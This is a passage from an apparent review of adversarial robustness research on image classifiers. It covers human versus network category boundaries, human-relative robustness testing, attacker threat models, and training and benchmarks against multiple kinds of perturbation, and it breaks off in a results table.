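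The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks. A few of the robust networks' pictures were recognisable, including some horses, dogs and deer from a network with 71% robust accuracy, whose ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000, and its pictures looked like noise.

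Salvatore and colleagues argue that the wide spread causes adversarial examples, because a class that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every picture. In their simplified geometric model, a random point is about 22 units (in ℓ2 distance) from a narrow class and about 7 from one that spreads in all directions. Even 7 is about four times the length of the longest perturbation the 8/255 limit allows, so this model alone doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

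The correlation with robustness may also have a simpler explanation. A robust network's confidence changes slowly as the picture changes, so the program has to alter the noise more before the confidence reaches 90%, and less of the original noise remains. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the measured set leaves out many real photographs of the class.

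### Whether photographs represent everything people would call a cat

The figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, not human perception. Salvatore and colleagues did not ask anyone which pictures they would accept as a cat. People also recognise drawings, silhouettes, photographs in false colours and photographs covered in noise. The comparison is therefore between a narrow sample of the images people accept and a deliberately broad search of the images a network accepts.

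In the strict mathematical sense, the human category has all 3,072 dimensions, because a clear photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a sufficiently small change in any direction. These small variations barely affect the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of pictures could matter. Suppose pixel values in photographs of a class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the ratio is 10. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13. Halving the photographs' contrast and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 raises it to about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. It is uncertain whether people could recognise such small pictures in that much noise. If they could, part of the gap between people and the most robust networks would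 come from the comparison with clean photographs.

The estimated spread also depends on how researchers search for a network's pictures. Tausani and colleagues applied the same neighbour-based method to 500 pictures that all kept a high score for the class "chickadee" in an adversarially trained network. They got only 10 to 30 dimensions, similar to real photographs, because their image generator kept the search among natural-looking pictures. The network and picture size were different, so this compares only loosely with the CIFAR-10 results.

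Even so, the difference between the standard networks and people is real and very large. A ratio of 3,060 requires pictures that are almost pure noise, and the samples look like noise. For the most robust networks, the samples suggest that a real gap remains, but its size is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same kind of search with people as the judges.

### Shared directions, different boundaries

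Reznik and colleagues reconcile their results with the earlier evidence by noting that adversarial training does not directly teach a network where category boundaries lie far from natural images. Their controversial pictures could be anything the generator was able to produce, and the searches that start from noise begin even farther from any photograph.

This explanation is incomplete, because the perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues worked on people at ten times the training radius. People and robust networks seem to agree fairly well about which changes make a dog look more like a cat, even well outside the ball, but they agree less about how much change it takes.

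Two experimenters can test the same robust network and the same people but disagree about how well the network predicts human perception, because they chose different perturbations. Suppose the network switches from "dog" to "cat" when a perturbation in a certain direction reaches a length of 12, and people switch at 24. A perturbation of 30 changes both answers, so an experimenter who tests at 30 will find that the network predicts human perception well. At 18, the network answers "cat" but people still see a dog. An experimenter who looks only for disagreements will collect pictures like this one and find that the network predicts badly.

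Making the network withstand a slightly larger ball would not necessarily move its switching point closer to 24 in every direction, and it would help even less with pictures that resemble no photograph. Reznik and colleagues suggest a different kind of training, in which a classifier learns what pictures of each class look like as well as which label to give them. Classifiers trained this way predicted people's answers better on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but it is not yet known whether they would also match people's category boundaries better on ImageNet.

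## Whether a model should copy human sensitivity or only human answers

A network and a group of people may switch from "dog" to "cat" at different points as an image is gradually changed. If people set the standard for what a picture shows, the network is wrong. But if people matter only as the usual source of the true label, the network may use any features that lead to that label, including details nobody can see.

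### Reasons to use people as the standard

The labels for most photographs are human conventions. For example, no natural boundary marks when a dog, gradually blended into a cat, stops being a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that a perturbed picture probably no longer matches any real scene, so it is hard to define a mistake without asking people. This is a good reason to match human answers but a weaker reason to copy how people arrive at them, because a naming convention doesn't require a particular method of recognition.

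Human vision also shows that broad robustness is possible. Some researchers have argued that networks must give up accuracy to gain robustness, but Borji replies that people have both. He suggests copying some of the brain's mechanisms, such as feedback connections, which most networks lack. A different mechanism might also work.

People who rely on a system also need to know when to distrust it, which is easier if its errors resemble their own. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, cite a skin-cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' pen marks with melanoma. A doctor would be unlikely to anticipate that error. The classifier's false-positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

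The evidence on whether people can anticipate networks' errors is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could predict how machines would label many kinds of adversarial picture. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of pictures and answer options. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

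A model that makes human-like errors is also less useful for checking people's work. If a doctor and a network each miss 10% of tumours independently, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same tumours, together they still miss 10%.

### Borji's alternative: the true label, at every size of change

Borji wants to drop the size limit from the definition of an adversarial example. If g(x) is the true label and the classifier f gets the original picture right, then x′ is an adversarial example whenever

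g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

This covers rotation, blur and visible perturbations, as long as the true label stays the same. It also avoids Borji's objection that norms treat all pixels alike.

Borji would then judge a model by its accuracy across the whole range of perturbation sizes. Suppose classifier A is 75% accurate under attacks of 8/255 and 20% accurate at 16/255, while B scores 70% and 60%. A leaderboard that tests only at 8/255 ranks A first. If the larger perturbations leave the true labels unchanged, B is the better choice for most purposes.

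Borji wants a model to agree with the true label, whether or not it responds as an ordinary person would. He treats human vision as a guide to features that are likely to be robust.

However, Borji also recommends that models ignore features that predict the label well but play no part in human vision. Models would then have to match people's reliance on features, at least in what they ignore. This conflicts with the goal of predicting the true label whenever a feature that people cannot see is a real sign of that label.

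### Signs of disease that radiologists miss

Medical scans contain such features. REDMOD, a Mayo Clinic program, looks for early pancreatic cancer in abdominal CT scans. Mayo Clinic reports that it identified 73% of the scans from patients who were later diagnosed, all of which doctors had originally read as normal. *Study shows AI outperforms radiologists in early detection* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that experienced radiologists identified 39%, and that the program detected the cancer an average of 475 days before the usual diagnosis. The test group contained 63 patients who later had the cancer and 430 who did not, according to *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (HealthDay, 2026).

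Here the true label depends on whether the patient has the disease, not on a convention about what the picture shows, so a radiologist who sees no sign of it can be wrong. A model that copied the radiologists' sensitivity would have missed about 21 more patients.

That does not show that REDMOD would help in a clinic. Few people who have an abdominal scan develop this cancer, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms could outnumber the cancers found. AGA's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis* notes that the program still needs testing on new patients as they come in. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of such programs, found that none has been shown to improve survival.

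Networks can also tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one such network whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. Most of what the network had learned still worked on the new photographs, but some of it probably applied only to the original collection.

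People can sometimes do without fine detail that a model uses. Makino and colleagues gave neural networks and ten radiologists the same 720 breast-screening exams, blurred by varying amounts. For soft tissue lesions, the blur barely affected the radiologists but made the networks worse at separating malignant cases from the rest. The networks were using fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the regions the radiologists found suspicious.

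The researchers then trained networks on blurred exams. These networks separated the soft tissue cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp exams, so fine detail had added little beyond what coarser features could supply. However, the study included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. For microcalcifications, which are tiny white specks of calcium, blur made both radiologists and networks perform worse, and retraining helped only slightly.

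Retraining a model without a given image detail tests that detail's value better than asking whether people can see it. If accuracy holds up, designers can make the model more like people with little loss. If accuracy falls, they have to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth having a model whose predictions rest on detail nobody can check by eye.

### Useful features that look like noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs are full of such invisible clues, and that adversarial examples exist because networks use them. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has chosen the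 worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a measure of furriness averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.3. The result, 0.5, still points to the right class. A faint pixel pattern might average 0.4, but an attacker who can lower it by 1.0 can bring it to −0.6, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy.

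Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the fragile features are useful on their own by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

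| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same wrong class for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because the visible features in that training set consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned "things shaped like dogs are cats" would get nearly every test dog wrong. The network must have learned from the perturbations to reach 43.7%.

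These features predict labels in new photographs from the same collection, but that doesn't mean a classifier should use them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates fragile features that are entangled with visible ones from fragile features that are artefacts of a dataset. An artefact may be useless on other data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive feature, only a blind spot in one network's weights, as Ilyas and colleagues had also acknowledged. Removing such a blind spot need not reduce accuracy.

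A feature that people cannot see can also be stable. REDMOD gave the same result on 90% to 92% of repeat scans, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. It evidently uses something more stable than random noise, though a repeat scan is an easier test than an adversarial attack.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because a feature counts as fragile only relative to the changes that people consider small. They conclude that robust and interpretable models need human priors, meaning preferences about which features to use that the data alone does not supply. Adversarial training supplies a prior, but not quite a human one. In a simplified model with two Gaussian classes, they prove that training against ℓ2 perturbations makes the distance measure the classifier learns more like ℓ2, which matches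 human vision poorly.

### Fooling people at a glance

People also make mistakes, and some resemble those of networks. Elsayed and colleagues added a stage to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of the human eye, then perturbed photographs to fool all ten at once. They showed 38 people the perturbed photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

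The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. A change that large might cause errors by degrading the image, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations turned upside down. Most participants made more errors with the upright perturbations, including 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment. The upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or about 0.66 standard deviations.

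In another condition, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues could call these answers mistakes only because they took the label that people give with unlimited time as the true one. Anyone who uses people as the standard therefore has to say which people, and how long they get to look. A classifier that matched the answers people give after seeing an image for 63 milliseconds would copy errors that the same people would correct with more time.

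More time may not fully remove the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to judge cats and dogs, and the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They caution that the upright version may have covered more of the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used perturbations of only 2 to 16 steps, a range that includes the standard limit of 8, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked which looked more like a given class. For example, they might see two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and pick the more cat-like one.

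| Choice between two versions of one picture | Participants | Choices matching the network, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards or away from its own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across all four perturbation sizes. Even at 2 steps, the bias was reliable, at about 0.2 standard deviations in each experiment. In the omelette-style task, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time at that size, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

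The omelette task is the most informative, because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, so they can't have been choosing just the sharper or less distorted picture. The perturbations influenced this choice, where the object itself didn't help people decide, but rarely changed what they thought the object was. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

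These results show a difference between human answers and human sensitivity. A model that copied only human answers would still label an omelette "omelette" after a change of 2 steps, but an exact copy of human sensitivity would include people's slight tendency to find the changed image more cat-like, which nobody has a reason to want in a classifier. The results also count against treating human vision as proof that complete robustness is possible, though people are clearly far more robust than the networks.

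Borji objected that the 2018 study's perturbations were visible, that its effects were small, and that blur or other distortions might explain them. The later experiments largely address the first and third objections, but the effects are still small. Borji also argues that visual illusions take great skill to create, whereas one calculated step can fool a network. That comparison is a little unfair because an attacker can read a network's weights but has no equivalent access to a brain.

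### Setting a requirement from human trials

Engineers can use human performance to decide which changes a model must tolerate without requiring it to see as people do. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test for systems such as those in self-driving cars. If a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either.

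They first need a scale for the change. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of a picture's visual information survives, and define the visual change as

Δv = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if the change is invisible according to a second formula or improves the picture. A value of 1 means that nothing useful is left. They then estimate how much of each kind of change people tolerate:

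1. Apply one kind of change, such as frost, to 1,000 photographs at random strengths, and calculate Δv for each.
2. Show each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and ask whether it contains a car. Five people judge each altered picture and five judge each original.
3. Sort the altered pictures by Δv, calculate people's accuracy at each level, and fit a smooth curve.
4. Find the level at which accuracy falls significantly below accuracy on the originals. This is the limit t_c.
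5. Repeat with consistency, the share of answers that match those for the original, to get a second limit, t_p.

About 2,000 people took part. The table gives some of the limits for ImageNet photographs.

| Change | Accuracy limit t_c | Consistency limit t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

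People tolerate nearly twice as much blur as colour jitter on this scale, so a single limit on Δv would not work for all changes. The limit also depends on the pictures. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs.

Under step 4, a study with fewer participants is less likely to detect a small drop in accuracy, so it tends to set a higher limit and hold the model to a stricter requirement. An equivalence test like the one in SCOOTER would avoid this problem, because weak data would lower the limit instead.

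### Testing a model against the requirement

Hu and colleagues test a model by applying the same kind of change to new photographs, keeping Δv within the human limit. The model must be at least as accurate on the changed photographs as on the originals. To be consistent, it must also keep its answer as often across the whole tolerated range as for the mildest changes.

For example, they drew 200 batches of 50 pictures to test a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy pictures, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, a model needs

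drop + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0.

Here the sum is 0.0145, so the network failed. None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. To pass with that standard deviation, the ResNet-50 would have had to do one percentage point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones, when it had less than half a point left to gain. Larger batches would reduce the problem. The size of the drop is more useful than whether a network passed. The ImageNet networks mostly lost less than one point, while one CIFAR-10 network lost eight when the contrast changed.

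The requirement also compares a model only with itself, so a classifier that labels every image "car" could meet it. Engineers would have to set a minimum accuracy as well.

### Comparing the whole curve

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dropped the cut-off and compared people and networks over the full range of Δv from 0 to 1, much as Borji had proposed. Their 7,718 participants sorted pictures with 14 kinds of corruption into 16 categories, again after 200 milliseconds. The area under an accuracy curve is the average accuracy across the range. Their main score is

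human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve).

A second score takes the area between the two accuracy curves where the model is more accurate than people and divides it by the area under the model's curve. Suppose people are 90% accurate in the lower half of the damage range and 50% accurate in the upper half, while a network scores 80% and 60%. Both average 70%. People lead by 10 points over half the range, an area of 0.05, so the network's main score is 1 − 0.05/0.70, or about 0.93. Its second score is about 0.07. In the main score, the network's higher accuracy on badly damaged pictures doesn't make up for its lower accuracy on mildly damaged ones.

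With Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached a main score of 1 for accuracy, though three did for consistency. Those three were also more accurate than people once Δv passed about 0.85. One of them was adversarially trained, so training in a norm ball doesn't rule out near-human tolerance of ordinary noise. The largest gaps were for blur. Fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures covering the full range of glass blur raised its score from 0.57 to 0.77.

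At very low noise, all 21 networks were more consistent than people. Nobody in either study saw the same picture twice, so people's measured inconsistency includes disagreement between viewers as well as mistakes made after a brief look. A network that matched people's consistency at this noise level would change its answer more often than it needs to.

The whole-curve comparison also works better for models that detect things people miss. Suppose a program like REDMOD finds 73% of early cancers on sharp scans and 50% after a slight blur, while radiologists find 39% on both. The program fails Hu and colleagues' requirement because its accuracy falls under a change that doesn't affect people. But if it stays ahead of the radiologists at every level of blur, it scores a perfect 1 on Shen and colleagues' measure.

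Both methods rely on VIF, which does not apply to rotations or shifts, so neither can test a classifier on the rotated dog. They also average over random corruptions, so a network could match people along the entire curve and still have no robust accuracy against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

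## Why attackers and conditions call for more than one threat model

Unlike bad weather, which damages images at random, an attacker chooses the damage based on what they want and what they have to leave intact. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an invisible change to an image they were given, but couldn't find a convincing one.

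### What an attacker may change and must preserve

Gilmer and colleagues describe five kinds of attacker, from the most restricted to the least:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways nobody can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it in any way that keeps its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
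- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may supply any image that looks real to people.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may supply any image with the required content, such as an advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may supply anything.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Some have the network's weights, while others can only submit pictures and see the outputs, perhaps only a few times. It also matters who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect the attack images and train on them. If the defender does and can't update the model afterward, the model has to withstand attacks nobody has seen yet.

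"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" counts well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, in which the attacker gets a random image from the dataset and may change it within a norm limit. In the paper's list of limits on attackers, the closest match to these rules is the indistinguishable perturbation, a change people can't see, even though norms predict visibility poorly. A subtle change can help real attackers, who may be able to deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But if no invisible change works, they can still try a visible one.

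An attacker who can choose the image may not need to change it. Suppose a filter misses 2% of prohibited pictures. Someone who uploads 100 of them unaltered will get about two through. If adversarial training raises the miss rate to 5%, about five will get through, so the defence helps this attacker.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, adds that the right balance depends on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share q of the images, the expected accuracy is

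(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × accuracy under attack.

A network that is 95% accurate without attackers and 0% accurate against them has higher overall accuracy than one that scores 85% and 50%, as long as attackers are present less than one sixth of the time. In a published comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the defended network became the better choice once attackers were present 7.1% of the time.

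### A road sign, a content filter and a face check

Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put stickers on it, pull a bag over it or knock it down. Passers-by may notice, but the next car can still miss the sign. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers have to handle missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind, as well as pedestrians in T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Much of the protection therefore has to come from parts of the car's control system other than the vision model.

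A content filter faces people who must preserve what the picture or video shows. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has an audience that wants the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person needs the victim to be recognisable, but people who see the pictures may report them. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. The platform also has advantages, since it can ban an account after one detected upload and retrain the filter on whatever got through.

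The changes an attacker can make to fool a face recognition system depend on who is watching. If guards stand beside a camera that screens for banned people, an attacker can use any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. If the attacker must impersonate a specific person on an approved list, a guard can compare the attacker's face with that person's, so a good mask is more useful than glasses that fool only the network. Nobody watches a thief try to unlock a stolen phone, so the thief can show it anything, though a phone that also measures depth will reject a flat picture.

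None of these attackers needs an invisible change. Gilmer and colleagues call their cases rough sketches and accept that a case that requires an invisible change might still emerge. But the cases differ so much that a single set of allowed changes could hardly describe them all.

### Robustness to one set of changes transfers poorly

Several threat models are needed because training a network against one can leave it vulnerable to others. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, at the time the best defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels away from the ink, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits stayed readable. A cruder attack, which needed no access to the weights, drew a randomly oriented line across the image and typically found an error within six tries.

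Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every test image in CIFAR-10. None of the resulting images stayed within the usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits of the original, though they look much the same to a person. They then searched for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels each way. An ordinary network classified 25.9% of images correctly under this attack. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes classified only 18.5% correctly, although it scored 53.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained on rotations and shifts instead scored about 82% on those and 0% under ℓ∞ attacks.

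Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, found that the direction of the effect depends on how coarse the change is. They used BigGAN, an image generator that builds a picture layer by layer. Small adjustments to early layers change coarse features, such as the shape of a building, while small adjustments to late layers change fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. They gradually increased the adjustment until the classifier gave a preset wrong answer, and five people voted on whether the picture still showed its original class. The table gives the average adjustment needed, so higher numbers mean more robustness. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

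| Classifier | Coarse (early layers) | Middle layers | Fine (late layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Ordinary EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Fooling the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 took adjustments 14 to 19 times as large as fooling the ordinary version when the changes were fine, but only about a third as large when they were coarse. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the trained networks have learned to ignore fine texture and so rely more on coarse features, which can also be unreliable. The trained networks were also much less accurate on ordinary photographs (about 55% to 58%, against 76%), which could explain part of the difference. When the program could adjust every layer at once, however, they withstood adjustments of about 36, compared with 4.2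 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training therefore helps against an attacker who can change everything, but it prepares a network poorly for changes such as a new viewpoint or a darker sky.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well robustness transferred to other attacks as the limit on perturbation size in training grew. They tested networks on six attacks left out of training, including adversarial fog, snow and warping. A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as networks trained on it.

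| ℓ∞ training limit (steps out of 255) | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Average on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness transfers to other attacks, and even training with the largest limit works better than no adversarial training. But once the limit exceeds about 4 to 8 steps, the network becomes more robust to the attack it trains on and less robust to the others. Anyone who looked only at the ℓ∞ column would choose a limit of 16 without seeing that robustness to the other attacks had dropped.

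### Average and worst-case scores

To test a model on several attacks, an evaluator has to combine the results. Let cᵢ(x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly under attack i, and 0 if it doesn't. With n attacks, the two usual scores are

average-case score = average over images of [ (c₁(x) + … + cₙ(x)) / n ]

worst-case score = average over images of [ min(c₁(x), …, cₙ(x)) ].

The worst-case score counts an image only if the model withstands every attack on it. Suppose we test two models on ten images, using a noise attack and a rotation attack.

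| Model | Withstands noise on | Withstands rotation on | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | images 1 to 8 | images 5 to 10 | 70% | 40% |
| B | images 1 to 6 | images 1 to 6 | 60% | 60% |

Model A has higher average accuracy, but it classifies only images 5 to 8 correctly under both attacks, so model B has higher worst-case accuracy. A's worst-case accuracy is also lower than its accuracy under either attack alone.

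In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) consider the worst-case score more natural for security, since an attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given image. An average score suits a camera exposed to fog, snow and glare at roughly known rates, as long as the evaluator weights each condition by how often it occurs.

### Training on several attacks at once

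Tramèr and Boneh turned the two scores into training methods. Both methods run every attack on each training image. The "max" method then trains on the attacked image with the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all the attacked images. The computation needed for either method grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

They also proved that a network sometimes can't be robust to two kinds of change at once. In their example, each label is +1 or −1 and comes with one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is a number that usually equals the label, while the weak clues are noisy numbers, each slightly more likely than not to have the same sign as the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum has an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so it almost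 always has the right sign.

An ℓ∞ attacker who can move every number by 0.06 shifts that sum from 300 to about −300 but barely changes the strong clue. An ℓ1 attacker, who is limited in the total of all changes, can reverse the strong clue with a total change of 2, but that would shift the sum of the weak clues by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands the first attacker and fails against the second, and one that relies on the weak clues does the opposite. According to the proof, no classifier can average less than 50% error against the two attackers, which is the error rate of random guessing.

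The trade-off is less extreme on photographs. On CIFAR-10, separate networks trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, each against the attack it was trained on. One network trained with the max method withstood both attacks on 61.1% of images. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, about five percentage points more.

Even this network would be vulnerable to an attacker who combines methods. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation and shift with a weaker ℓ∞ change, the accuracy of a network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Rowe and colleagues allowed each attack its full strength, and the accuracy of one of their networks fell from 49.9% against either attack to 14.3% against the combination. Another network, trained on a random alternation of ℓ∞ changes, rotations and combinations, was 35.3% accurate against the combination.

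*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) warns that the max and avg methods can lead to unexpected trade-offs between attacks and may not give the best worst-case result. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes picking one attack at random at each training step, so that the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of attacks. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the list of attacks with one broader set of image changes.

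### Benchmarks with many attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Some attacks are harder than others, so they score a network on attack P with the ratio

100 × (accuracy under P) / (best achievable accuracy under P).

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy against each attack, so the benchmark uses the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack alone as an estimate. If that network gets 60% and the tested network gets 30%, the score is 50. One leaderboard averages the 180 scores, and the other takes the lowest.

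The highest average score was 67.76, from a network trained on three norms with extra data. The highest of the networks' lowest scores was only 3.30, from a network trained with a version of perceptual adversarial training, so every network had at least one attack on the list that almost completely defeated it. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to withstand. The lowest score is a strict measure because a single very strong attack among the 180 can determine it.

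Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues greatly enlarged their set of attacks when they revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). The revised set has 19 attacks outside the ℓp norms. Some overlay wood-grain rings or coloured polygons, and others add snowflakes or pixelate parts of the picture. Developers can use eleven of the attacks to tune a defence, and the other eight are for testing only. A network's score is its average accuracy under those eight, at strengths that a study with human viewers found to preserve what the picture shows.

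| Network | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Eight test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Training a ResNet-50 in a norm ball clearly helps against new attacks. But larger networks trained on far more images did even better without norm-ball training, and one of them had no ℓ∞ robustness at all. ℓ∞ accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing between networks of different designs. Even the best network in the table failed nearly three quarters of the time.

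### Adapting to attacks as they appear

A defender who can update the model doesn't have to foresee every attack. Dai and Xiang (2024), in *Position*, argue that a defence should include a quick way to adapt to new attacks. This would suit a content filter, whose operators see new attacks as people upload them. It helps less when a car reaches a junction where someone has just altered the sign.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) built such a method in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They first train a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks. They then add small pixel shifts, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring one at a time, with ten passes through the data for each new attack.

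The difficulty is forgetting. When the network trained only on pixel shifts in the second stage, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

average over images of [ max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ],

where h is the network's list of class scores. They prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks can't be much larger than a multiple of the distances the two attacks can move these scores. If neither attack can move them far, the network does about equally well under both. With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalty also helped before any new attack arrived. The network that had trained only on ℓ2 attacks withstood all four on 31.3% of images, compared with 1.2% without the penalty.

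They then compared the final network, whose training at each stage had also included the earlier attacks, with networks trained on all four attacks from the start.

| Training | Average case | Worst case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max method | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
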